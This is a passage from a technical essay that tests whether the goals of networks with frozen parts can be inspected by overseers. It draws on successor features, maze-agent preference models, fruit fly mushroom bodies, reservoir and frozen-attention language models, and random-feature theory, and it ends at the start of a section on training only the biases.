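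Barreto and colleagues also point out a trivial way to bring any reward into the span, by making the reward itself one of the features. If φ₁ is the complete reward function, then w is just (1, 0, 0, …), and the definition of φ₁ contains everything about what the agent pursues. An overseer who reads only w would learn almost nothing about the goal. They could learn it from w if the same behaviour came from informative weights on simple features.

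Another limit is that successor features ψ^π predict what will happen if the agent keeps following a particular policy π, and changing w does not change π. Suppose action A in the coffee example leads to a fork, where one path has mostly coffee and the other has three meals. The agent learned ψ = (2, 0.5) for A while following a policy that always takes the coffee path. If w then changes to (0, 1), the agent values A at 0.5 and B at 2, so it chooses B. The best plan would have been to choose A and take the other path, for three meals. The value of 0.5 is correct for the old policy but leads the agent to a worse choice under its new goal. An earlier goal can therefore still affect behavior through the features, and inspecting w would not reveal it.

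Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies. At each step, the agent uses the current w to score every action under every stored policy, then takes the highest-scoring action. They prove that, if the predictions are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. If the predicted values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

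*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020), a later article by some of the same researchers, illustrates this with a commuter who passes two cafés. One route has length 4, coffee that rates 3 and food that rates 5. With weights of −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, its value is −3. When the commuter is hungry and the weight on food rises to 1, the value becomes 2, which the commuter can work out without any new learning. By switching between stored routes along the way, the commuter can also follow a path that matches none of them from start to finish, such as one that goes directly to the first café, then to the second and then to the office. But the commuter would never go from the first café to the second unless one of the stored routes already connected them in that order.

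Another test of the method used a grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food. The agent had learned one policy for seeking coffee and one for seeking food. Given new weights that rewarded coffee and penalised food, it immediately did reasonably well, although it had never learned to avoid anything. An agent that learned this task from scratch started far behind but eventually overtook it.

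*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) gives a single bound that covers both limits. The agent's value falls short of the best possible value by at most the sum of three terms. One grows with the distance between the new w and the nearest w for which the agent has a stored policy, another with the part of the reward that φ cannot express, and the third with the errors in the learned ψ.

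### Which features make good goals possible

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is an extreme case of separating ability from goal. The agent first explores or studies an environment without knowing its task. When it later receives a reward function, it has to act well without further training or planning. Researchers sometimes call such agents behavioural foundation models, by analogy with pretrained language models.

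The usual approach trains one network to produce successor features for a whole family of policies. Each policy has its own list of weights, z, and chooses the action for which ψ(s, a, z)·z is largest. Given a reward function r, the agent computes

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

This is the regression formula for a readout with the penalty β set to zero. If r lies in the span of φ, the regression recovers it exactly and the corresponding policy is optimal, as *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes z as fully encoding the reward function once φ is given.

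Unlike a readout, z appears twice in ψ(s, a, z)·z. It is an input that determines which policy the network makes predictions about, and it also supplies the weights on those predictions. Changing only the second z would bring back the fork problem, because the new goal's weights would be applied to the old policy's predictions. Redirecting the agent properly requires changing both. The goal is still a short list of numbers in a known place, but it affects computation throughout the network. In many cases the agent doesn't store it, since the user supplies it when setting the task.

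Touati and colleagues tested how much the choice of φ matters. They compared ten kinds of features, including those of an untrained, randomly initialised network, on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. They also tested the forward-backward method, which learns its features and predictions together. The table gives some scores from one of their three datasets, averaged over ten runs. "Laplacian" features are trained to change little from one step to the next while remaining distinct from one another. On a ring, they include the sine and cosine above.

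| Task | Random features | Laplacian features | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot: stand | 919 | 720 | 815 |
| Four-legged robot: walk | 586 | 410 | 528 |
| Two-legged walker: walk | 152 | 748 | 760 |
| Maze: reach a given place | 9 | 707 | 710 |

Random features beat both other methods on the four-legged robot, which surprised Touati and colleagues, but failed almost completely in the maze. The walker's tasks also consist of things like staying upright and moving at a certain speed, so simple rewards can't fully explain why random features did so well on the robot. Features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the state and then reconstruct it, also did badly in the maze, scoring only 4 on the same dataset. As with x and y in the square room, features that accurately describe where the agent is may not be good for specifying where it should go.

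Averaged over all tasks and datasets, the forward-backward method reached 81 percent of the score of a standard algorithm trained on each task's rewards, and Laplacian features reached 74 percent. Both methods learn their features from experience. Even in the random-feature agents, Touati and colleagues trained the networks that predict ψ and choose the actions, and left only φ random. These agents are therefore more like a pretrained network with a new last layer than like a reservoir. Their results support the idea that ability and goal are separate, but not the idea that an untrained part supplies the ability.

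Later work has mostly tried to find better features. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the best ones for agents that stay close to a reference policy. The same features are best whether the tasks are random destinations, random rewards spread over every state, or a few rewards placed at random. When the agent values the distant future almost as much as the present, these features capture long-range structure in the environment. They usually differ from Laplacian features, but not by much compared with the alternatives that Touati and colleagues tested. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gets good results by training features to predict their own next values, a simpler approach that had performed inconsistently in Touati and colleagues' comparison.

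However, no finite list of features can cover every goal if the agent moves continuously. Touati and Ollivier proved in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) that an exact forward-backward representation gives the optimal policy for any reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action, and continuous movement makes that number infinite. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount.

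Zheng and colleagues also built a simpler version that learns predictions for only one fixed policy and improves on that policy once when it receives a reward. The fork problem applies to this version in theory, but it performed 24 percent better on average than the original method across ten simulated domains. This is because the original's predictions and policies depend on each other and may fail to settle during training. Predictions tied to an old policy may therefore do less harm than the fork example suggests, at least on standard benchmarks.

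### Scores that summarise an agent's preferences

Brown and Young studied maze agents that are ordinary networks, trained by reinforcement learning to reach objects of particular colours and shapes. The agents were not built with a separate list of goal weights, but their preferences were consistent enough for a single score per object to predict most of their choices. If a few weights on colours and shapes can reproduce those scores, the agents at least behave as if they had a goal vector.

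Those scores came from testing each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts at each pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that none of the agents had seen in training. The scores' accuracy of nearly 90 percent on held-out pairs excludes pairs in which an agent chose the two objects almost equally often, and it covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

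Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their model, called latent policy gradients, describes an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. In its simplest form, the value of an object is v = w·φ, where φ marks the object's colour and shape with ones and everything else with zeros. The probability that the agent reaches the object when there is no other object in the maze is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training on an object raises its value to some target c. If each stage of training runs until the value stops changing, the model's update is

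w_new = w_old + ((c − w_old·φ) / ‖φ‖²) φ

This is the smallest change to w that gives the training object the value c. Each object has one colour and one shape, so ‖φ‖² is 2, and the update splits the difference between c and the object's current value equally between the colour and shape weights.

The formula shows why early goals persist. If c is 1 and the weights start at zero, training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a weight of ½ each. Training on a red cross in the second stage then gives red and cross ½ each without reducing the weights on blue and diamond, so the agent ends up valuing a blue diamond as much as a red cross. In Brown and Young's experiments, an agent that had first learned to reach blue diamonds also kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds after the second stage.

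Suppose the second object is a red diamond instead. It already has a value of ½ because of its shape, so only ½ is missing, and red and diamond each gain ¼. The weights become ½ for blue, ¾ for diamond and ¼ for red. Training on a red diamond alone would have given red ½. The feature that both stages share gains more weight, and because it already had some, the new feature gains less. Brown and Young found this pattern in their agents too.

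The full model adds a matrix that makes some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. The matrix corresponds to the scale of the wall feature in the CoinRun example. The model uses 57 fitted settings, shared by all 298 agents in the larger set, and correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.71 percent of clear comparisons. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages, much better than a version that considered only the latest stage.

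The model's good fit gives an overseer no reason to expect to find these ten numbers inside the network. Each agent has about 4.8 million weights, and Brown and Young fitted the model to the agents' choices, not to their weights or activations. A good fit is equally compatible with a network that stores a list of values and one that spreads its preferences over every layer. The model also seems incomplete as a description of the choices. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, although order clearly affected agents whose two training objects shared a feature. All the agents had the same design, and Brown and Young trained each one only once.

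### Learned values in the fruit fly

The fruit fly's mushroom body, a brain region, resembles a random feature model with a trained readout. Smells reach it through about 50 types of projection neurons, which connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells. According to *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (2020), each Kenyon cell has an average of 5.6 claw-like endings that receive these inputs, and it fires only when several of them are active together. Each smell therefore activates a small, distinctive set of Kenyon cells. These cells connect to output neurons that influence whether the fly approaches or avoids the smell.

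Learning takes place mainly at the synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons. If a smell coincides with an electric shock, the shock activates certain dopamine neurons, which release dopamine onto synapses that promote approach. Of these, the synapses from Kenyon cells that the smell just activated weaken, so the fly tends to avoid the smell afterwards. Other smells activate mostly different Kenyon cells, so their values change much less. In successor-feature terms, the Kenyon cells resemble φ and the strengths of their output synapses resemble w.

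The wiring into the Kenyon cells differs from fly to fly, so copying the output synapses of one fly into another would not copy its likes and dislikes, for the same reason that a readout fitted to one reservoir is useless on another. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, found that flies could learn even arbitrary, artificially generated input patterns as cues. This would be expected if the features are general-purpose and the readout gives them their meaning.

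But the resemblance is inexact, because the wiring isn't entirely random. The review *Drosophila olfaction* (2022) reports that early studies found Kenyon cells taking inputs from random sets of projection neurons, but a fuller map showed that inputs carrying food smells meet on the same Kenyon cells more often than by chance. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (2025) treats the wiring as a hybrid and connects it to the flies' preferences.

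The most direct evidence comes from Chan, Kalle Kossio and Tavosanis (2026), in *Biased connectivity shapes food odor categorization in the Drosophila mushroom body*. They recorded how different types of Kenyon cells responded to smells. In αβ cells, and partly in α′β′ cells, responses to food smells were separate from responses to smells that matter to flies in other ways. The γ cells showed no such grouping. Computer simulations indicated that biased inputs to the αβ cells largely accounted for the difference. A readout on these cells can learn to treat all food smells alike more easily than it can learn an arbitrary grouping. The bias therefore makes some goals easier to learn than others, but it isn't itself a goal, since the fly can still learn to approach or avoid what the cells represent.

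Selection can also happen one step earlier. A smaller group of Kenyon cells handles vision, and *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2024) finds that they sample at random from their available inputs. But those inputs come from only 469 of the 7,851 visual projection neurons in the study's brain map. What the other neurons detect is mostly unavailable to this readout, just as the centre of the room was unavailable to the agent with only x and y.

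Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, found that the output neurons respond similarly in different flies without any learning, even though the Kenyon cells respond differently. Each output neuron combines signals from so many Kenyon cells that much of the individual variation averages out. Flies can therefore share a response that training didn't produce, though similar responses needn't produce similar preferences.

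The trained synapses record that a particular smell predicts a shock, but they don't determine what counts as good or bad for the fly. The shock is bad because of how it activates dopamine neurons, and the fly doesn't have to learn this. If those neurons responded to sugar instead, the fly would learn to avoid the smell of food under the same learning rule. So the fly's learned likes and dislikes are stored in its readout, but the drives behind them depend on circuits that existed before the learning.

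The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar division in the human brain in his essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He argues that about 96 percent of the brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns from scratch, starting with nothing useful in its connections. The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome largely specifies. These circuits produce innate drives such as hunger and aversion to pain, and send the signals that train the rest of the brain. A specific ambition, such as becoming a doctor, is learned, but it became attractive because of signals that trace back to the innate circuits.

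Neuroscientists disagree about how much structure the cortex has before it learns anything. But if Byrnes is right, the brain nearly reverses the arrangement assumed in the argument about oversight. The part that learns provides the specific ambitions and most of the ability, while the part that doesn't learn provides the drives. Someone who inspected only the learned part could find a person's current ambitions but miss the drives that will shape new ones.

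## What fixed random features can and cannot do

Premise 1 of the argument about oversight is that the untrained part of a network supplies much of its capability. This is true of reservoirs when they predict a chaotic signal. Text is a harder test because predicting the next word can require grammar, factual knowledge and the ability to retrieve information from many words earlier.

### Reservoirs as language models

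Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, trained echo state networks on about 100 million words of English, roughly as many as a child encounters by age 13. The reservoirs had between 1,024 and 65,536 units, and the readout turned their activations into a score for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. For comparison, they trained every weight of two other networks on the same text. One had the design of GPT-2, an early transformer language model from OpenAI. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network with trained gates that control what it keeps in memory. Each network went through the text once.

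The grammar test used pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. The loss in the table is the average negative log probability that the model gave the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Trained weights | All weights | Loss on held-out text | Grammar score |
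|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, 1,024 units | 26 million | 28 million | 5.02 | 56.2% |
| Reservoir, 32,768 units | 43 million | 45 million | 4.63 | 60.0% |
| Reservoir, 65,536 units | 59 million | 63 million | 4.69 | 60.5% |
| GPT-2 design | 124 million | 124 million | 4.80 | 58.7% |
| LSTM | 54 million | 54 million | 4.12 | 67.8% |

The two larger reservoirs beat the transformer on both measures, although training never changed their internal connections. But a single pass through 100 million words is very little training for a transformer. OpenAI's GPT-2, which has the same number of weights but was trained on far more text, scored 82.2 percent on the grammar test. The LSTM is a more informative comparison because it is also recurrent and learned well from the small dataset. It had fewer weights than the largest reservoir and did far better than all the reservoirs. Its loss corresponds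 to choosing among about 62 equally likely tokens, while the best reservoir's corresponds to about 103.

These models are also a bad fit for premise 4, that the trained part is small. The readout of the largest reservoir contained 59 million of the network's 63 million weights, because a large vocabulary needs a large readout. The frozen connections were few, but their layout affected the loss. A fully connected reservoir of 4,096 units had a loss of 5.10, worse than that of the sparse reservoir with a quarter as many units.

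In *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (2025), Köster and Uchida compared reservoirs and transformers with equal numbers of trained weights, up to about 155,000. The models read 32 characters of Shakespeare and predicted the next one. The best loss was 1.67 for a transformer and 2.01 for a plain reservoir. A third design reached 1.73. It had a small trained network that looked at the reservoir's state and computed new readout weights for every character. The largest version of this design used a reservoir of only 160 units, while the largest plain reservoir had 2,600. A more elaborate trained part therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap to the transformer, with far fewer random units to work with. (Reservoirs trained much faster in this comparison, but Köster and Uchida left out the cost of running the reservoir itself, on the assumption that special hardware could do it almost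 instantly.)

### Transformers with frozen attention weights

A reservoir's memory fades, so it is poorly suited to looking up a particular word from much earlier. Transformers do this with attention. If h_i is the list of activations at position i, attention scores how relevant an earlier position j is by computing

score(i, j) = (W_Q h_i)·(W_K h_j)

where the matrices W_Q and W_K produce what researchers call queries and keys. Attention converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Position i then receives a mixture of information from the earlier positions in those proportions, and a third matrix, W_V, determines what information each position passes on.

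In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) built a model called Frozen-QK, which keeps W_Q and W_K at their random starting values in every layer. They still trained W_V, the MLPs, the embedding and the unembedding, which make up most of the network. In the small version used for one memory test, 92 percent of the weights were trainable. Their second model, MixiT, replaces the attention weights with fixed random numbers, so how much one position receives from another doesn't depend on the text. MixiT also trains nearly everything else.

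| Test | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log perplexity on Fineweb-edu (web text) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Log perplexity on Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Retrieval | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether a Yelp review is positive | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

Log perplexity is the same kind of loss as before, so lower is better. In the retrieval test, the model sees up to 30 pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must give its value. (These keys are tokens in the text, not the keys that W_K computes.) On this test, Frozen-QK nearly matched the standard transformer, but MixiT failed. MixiT did as well as the others on addition and on the reviews, which apparently don't require this kind of lookup.

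Frozen-QK can look things up because the attention score depends on h_i and h_j as well as the random matrices. Training can still change h_i and h_j, through the embedding and the earlier layers, until the right pairs of positions score highly under those matrices. Dong and colleagues found a two-step circuit of this kind, called an induction head, in a model that had learned retrieval. In the first layer, each value attended to the key just before it and stored a record of that key. In the second layer, the repeated key at the end attended to the value with the matching record.

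The near-equal scores therefore only weakly support premise 1. The frozen matrices compare two positions in an arbitrary way, and the trained parts adapt the inputs to that comparison. Freezing other parts can do much more damage. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers to memorise 262,144 random associations. The standard model learned all of them, Frozen-QK learned 69 percent, and a model with frozen MLPs learned only 19 percent. The frozen-MLP model had about half as many trainable weights as the standard one, but it also stored less than half as much per trainable weight.

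Random layers can destroy information. Dong and colleagues took a design from Zhong and Andreas, a transformer in which only the embedding and unembedding are trained, and tested it on adding ten-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 100 percent with 2 layers but only 24 percent with 8. They attribute the drop to token representations becoming more alike as they pass through more random layers. In Maass and colleagues' terms, the frozen part loses its separation property, and no readout can compensate for that loss.

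### Inferring the task from the input

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. This ability is called in-context learning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) showed that a simple form of it does not require trained features.

A toy version has two tasks. One is to copy a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and the other is to reverse its sign. The input contains one solved example, x₁ with its answer y₁, followed by a new number x₂. The correct answer is always

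y₁x₁x₂

because y₁x₁ equals 1 if the example shows copying and −1 if it shows reversing. If a network has this product among its features, a readout that gives it a weight of 1 and ignores everything else performs both tasks. When ridge regression fits a single task, reversing the targets reverses the readout. Here, one readout serves two opposite tasks, and the example in the input selects between them.

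Turnbull and Simon studied a larger version in which each task is a list of d numbers, β, and the correct answer for an input x is β·x plus some noise. The learner sees L solved examples and then has to answer for a new x. Its training tasks come from a limited pool, and it is tested on tasks from outside that pool. The learner is a kernel machine or a random feature network, so training changes only the readout.

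Models with fixed random features fit low-degree polynomials first and higher-degree ones as they get more data. A polynomial's degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one term. This progression produces three phases.

At first the learner fits only the degree-one pattern. It outputs μ·x, where μ is the average of all the training tasks, regardless of the solved examples.

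The learner then finds a degree-three pattern, a sum of products like the one in the toy version. The inputs are scaled so that yᵢxᵢ averages β/d, and adding up L examples therefore gives roughly Lβ/d, which points in the direction of the true task. On average, the learner now behaves as if the task were

μ + (L / (L + d + 1)) (β − μ)

With 96 examples and 3 dimensions, this is 96 percent of the way from the average task to the true one, whether or not the true task was in the training pool.

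With still more data, the learner picks up higher-degree terms. These reflect accidental features of the training pool, such as whether its tasks are lopsided around their average, and they pull the learner's guess towards the nearest training task. This improves its training score, because every training example comes from the pool, but makes it worse at new tasks.

In a random feature network with d = 4 and L = 5, the error on new tasks fell between about 100,000 and a million training examples, then rose after about 10 million. Turnbull and Simon also trained ordinary 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks. These made the same shift from generalising to memorising, but removing one of the pool's accidental features, its kurtosis, prevented memorisation throughout training. A pool of well-chosen tasks can also be tiny. A random feature network trained on just four tasks in three dimensions,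 balanced around zero, handled new tasks almost perfectly and had not started to memorise after a billion examples.

A frozen layer and a trained readout can together have this capability, which supports premise 1. However, Turnbull and Simon chose the distribution of the random features to suit the problem. They made the features linear in the final x and left out families of terms that the solution doesn't use, because a general-purpose kernel would have needed an enormous number of examples. The tasks are also all linear, so they are much simpler than following instructions in English.

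For the argument about oversight, the second phase is awkward. Suppose the training tasks average zero. Reversing the sign of every answer in the solved examples then reverses the task that the network carries out, while its frozen weights and its readout stay exactly the same. Someone who inspected the readout could learn at best that the network does whatever its examples indicate. The readout stores a procedure for inferring tasks, and the input controls which task the network pursues at a given moment. (The readout has more influence in the third phase, when it biases the network towards tasks from the training pool.)

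Fitting β·x is too narrow a task to count as a goal, but an agent that takes its goal from its input could be built in the same way. The forward-backward agents similarly act on a list of weights that the user's reward function determines. People overseeing such an agent would need to pay attention to what it reads as well as what it learned.

### The cost of not knowing the direction

A readout trained on random features that were fixed before the task was known can fail to fit even a linear target. Suppose the target is w*·x, a weighted sum of d input numbers, where the vector w* has length 1. A single trainable unit can match it by adjusting d weights. A readout trained on r frozen units, each computing a weighted sum of the inputs with random weights, can only produce combinations of those r random directions. If r is less than d, w* almost certainly points partly outside them. *On the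 Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that if r is at most d/2, the mean squared error is almost certain to be at least a quarter of the target's mean square, whatever the readout weights.

For a linear target, about d random units are enough. The number needed rises steeply when the target involves products of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a polynomial of degree up to 3 can contain the following terms.

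| Degree | Terms of this degree | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 500,500 | 501,501 |
| 3 | 167,167,000 | 167,668,501 |

The space of polynomials of degree at most k in d inputs has dimension "d + k choose k". A linear readout on K fixed features can produce at most a K-dimensional space of functions. With 1,000 inputs, it therefore needs at least 501,501 features to represent every polynomial of degree at most 2, and nearly 168 million for degree at most 3. If the target is equally likely to point in any direction in the degree-2 space, 50,000 features capture less than 10 percent of its squared size on average.

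The same count explains why general-purpose features need so many training examples for in-context learning. A prompt with L solved examples in d dimensions contains about Ld numbers, which form about L²d²/2 pairwise products. Turnbull and Simon estimate that a general-purpose kernel needs roughly that many training examples before it reaches the second phase, because it fits the irrelevant products first. For a prompt with 100 solved examples in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 5 billion training examples.

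### A neuron that random features cannot match

Yehudai and Shamir prove a much stronger limit for a target that is about as simple as a nonlinear function can be, a single ReLU neuron:

max(0, w*·x + b*)

The inputs are d independent numbers from the standard bell curve. The neuron's weight vector w* has length d³, and its bias b* has a particular value of at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size. Suppose a readout on r random features approximates this neuron with a mean squared error of 1/50 or less. Then, for large enough d and with probability very close to one,

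r × (largest readout weight) ≥ e^(cd) / (200d⁴)

where c is a positive constant. So the number of features, the size of the readout weights, or both must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The features can come from a random network of any depth, as long as its first layer is a random linear map and its outputs aren't themselves exponentially large. A second version of the theorem covers features from any fixed distribution, including those of kernel machines, but guarantees only that some neuron of this size is out of reach.

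Ordinary training easily learns single ReLU neurons from such inputs, because gradient descent can turn a unit's weights towards w*, whereas frozen weights keep their initial direction. Most proofs that training succeeds leave out the bias, but Yehudai and Shamir don't consider it a real obstacle.

The proof builds a wave that rises and falls repeatedly along one direction by adding and subtracting about 6d² ReLU neurons that share that direction but have different biases. Waves along two random directions are almost uncorrelated, and a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many such directions. Any fixed function can correlate noticeably with only a few of these waves, so a feature drawn independently of w* almost certainly has an exponentially small correlation with the wave along w*. Approximating that wave with random features would therefore take exponentially many features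 or enormous weights. If random features could closely match every neuron in the sum without these, they could also match the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they can't match. Because the random features favour no direction, this holds whichever way w* points.

The theorem concerns very precise matches. With 1,000 inputs, w*·x typically has a size of about a billion, while the permitted error is typically about 0.14. It needs this precision because small errors in 6d² neurons could add up to a large error in the wave. A rough match can be much cheaper. Consider a ReLU neuron with no bias, and write z for its total input, scaled to have a variance of 1. Since

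max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2

the neuron is a straight line plus a V shape, and a parabola fits the V shape fairly well. The best polynomial of degree 2 accounts for 96.7 percent of the variance in the neuron's output. Degree 3 adds nothing, because the V shape is symmetrical. Degree 4 raises the figure to 98.6 percent, but with 1,000 inputs, the space of polynomials has then grown from about half a million dimensions to 42 billion. The trainable neuron needs 1,001 numbers, including its bias, and fits exactly.

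Random feature models can capture the broad shape of a function with a manageable number of features, but the number needed for each further refinement grows very quickly. This probably explains much of why they do well in some experiments and badly in others. Barbier and colleagues found a gap between random features and an optimally trained network even without requiring extreme precision. When the target was a network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, the random feature model fell short even with 33,750 features, about three times the number of weights in the target. Given enough data, the optimally trained network's hidden units line up with the target's, which frozen units can't do. However, practical training methods don't always reach that optimum.

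### Random weights against pretrained weights

If the frozen part of a network has already learned from other data, it may contain the directions that random features lack. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tested this with six consecutive layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model from Google. Bektursun kept these layers frozen and trained only about 6 million weights around them to handle strings of bits. For comparison, Bektursun replaced the Gemma layers with six frozen random layers of the same width.

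The scores below are error rates per bit on sequences of length 30, where guessing gives 0.5. Rule 90 is a simple rule that computes each new bit in a row from its two neighbours.

| Task | Random layers (two runs) | Gemma layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.181 |
| Binary addition | 0.380 and 0.379 | 0.209 |
| Rule 90 | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.252 |

Neither kind of layer did very well at this length, which is longer than the training sequences. At length 20 on Rule 90, however, the Gemma layers got 0.02 percent of the bits wrong, while the random layers got 45.9 and 48.6 percent wrong, which is close to guessing.

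Bektursun also tried simulated robot tasks, which are even further from text. In a task that involves moving two cubes, a single frozen, pretrained Gemma layer led to success in 60 percent of attempts, compared with about 1 percent for a random layer of the same design. The 60 percent is an average over three very different runs, one of which collapsed to zero. The gap was much smaller in a task with a drawer, a window and other objects, where the pretrained layer reached 97 percent and the random one 87 percent. The random Gemma layers were at a disadvantage because Gemma's attention behaves oddly with random weights. But a random layer in the style of GPT-2, which doesn't have this problem, also failed completely in its one run on the cubes.

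Pretrained features weren't always better. On a standard chaotic signal, an echo state network had less than half the error of the Gemma layers (0.051 against 0.122), and a small, fully trained LSTM had an error of only 0.003. A small transformer trained from scratch also beat the Gemma layers at copying. So the advantage of pretraining depends on whether the new task can use what the model learned from text. A random reservoir already provides most of the features needed to predict a smooth signal from its recent past.

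Premise 1 is therefore true of some networks, mainly those whose task depends on recent inputs or on fairly simple combinations of a few numbers. It becomes less plausible as the inputs grow and the task depends on finding particular directions among them, as language seems to. The frozen Gemma layers supply a great deal of capability only because pretraining shaped them. Counting such layers as "untrained" would make premise 1 true for large language models but premise 2 false, because those layers hold much of what the network has learned.

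## Training parts other than the output layer

Premise 4 of the argument about oversight is that the trained part of a network is small, known and near the output. This is true of a reservoir because its designer chose to train only the readout. Other researchers have frozen most of a network and trained its input layer, its biases or just its prompt. In several of these experiments the readout kept its random starting weights, so whatever the network learned had to be elsewhere.

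### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only a transformer's embedding and unembedding (the output layer). The embedding gave each token a list of 1,024 numbers and added a second list to mark the token's position. The roughly 25.2 million weights in the two blocks between the embedding and unembedding stayed random. The number of trained weights ranged from about 90,000 to 627,000, depending on the task.

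The networks had to learn four tasks. In modular addition, they added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 199, and they were tested on pairs held back from training. The retrieval and ten-digit addition tasks were like those Dong and colleagues later used for their frozen-attention models. The last task was to judge whether a string of up to 60 parentheses was balanced. The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts.

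| Task | Embeddings and output layer trained | Output layer only | Embeddings only | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

Training only the output layer treats the transformer as a reservoir, and it mostly failed. On modular addition, the model scored no better than guessing, although it fitted 47.9 percent of the training pairs, so it had memorised some answers without learning to add. On retrieval and ten-digit addition, it did about as well as a transformer whose attention Zhong and Andreas had replaced with a plain running sum (17.7 and 26.4 percent), so the readout apparently gained very little from the random attention.

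Training only the embeddings solved three of the four tasks completely. On the fourth, modular addition, it fitted 68.3 percent of the training pairs but almost none of the new ones. When Zhong and Andreas trained both the embeddings and the output layer, the embeddings placed the 199 numbers around circles, which turns addition into rotation. Training the embeddings alone may have failed because a random output layer has no matching circle from which to read the answer.

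The two-unit network from earlier shows how an input layer can determine the task. Its frozen units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and with readout weights (1, 1) and bias −1 it outputs yes when the inputs are equal. Suppose we also freeze the readout and add a trainable embedding that multiplies each input by a weight. The network behaves as before if both weights are 1, but if training sets the second weight to −1, the units receive x₁ − x₂ and its negative, and the network outputs yes when the inputs are unequal. Because the units and readout are the same in both cases, an overseer could distinguish the two networks only by examining the embedding.

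### What the random layers have to offer

Zhong and Andreas explain their results by what they call subspace selection. The 1,024 activations at one position in the text can be treated as a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the frozen layers already compute some function of every point in it. Training the embeddings moves the inputs to a small part of the space where this function happens to be useful.

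To test this, they looked for the principal components of the activations, the directions along which activations vary most. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73 percent of the variance of the embeddings in the random transformer, compared with 42 percent in the fully trained one. The ten most variable individual units accounted for only about 3 percent, so the useful directions involved many units. In retrieval, however, the random transformer's activations were less concentrated in a few directions than those of the fully trained one.

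A better test was to train only the embeddings and output layer of one random transformer to imitate another. The trained transformer could imitate very narrow targets, but its error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 16 and then 32. Random layers seem to contain many small computations but few large ones.

This would explain why the method did badly at memorising. Zhong and Andreas used transformers of width 128 and 262,144 random associations of 9 bits each. The fully trained transformer learned 80.5 percent of them, or 2.88 bits per trained weight. The random one, with only its ends trained, learned 4.5 percent, or 0.41 bits per trained weight. Its frozen layers were drawn before the associations were known, so the trained ends had to hold all of the information about them.

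Zhong and Andreas also tested language modeling on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. A random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. Fully trained transformers reached 1.35, equivalent to about 4. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but made little sense. In one of them, "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower." A fully trained transformer of width 32, with 0.7 million weights, did about as well as the random one, which had 10 million trained weights. Using four random layers instead of two made the loss slightly worse.

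In the language experiment, the trained embedding and unembedding had 10 million weights, more than the about 6.3 million in the two transformer blocks of width 512.

### Training only the biases

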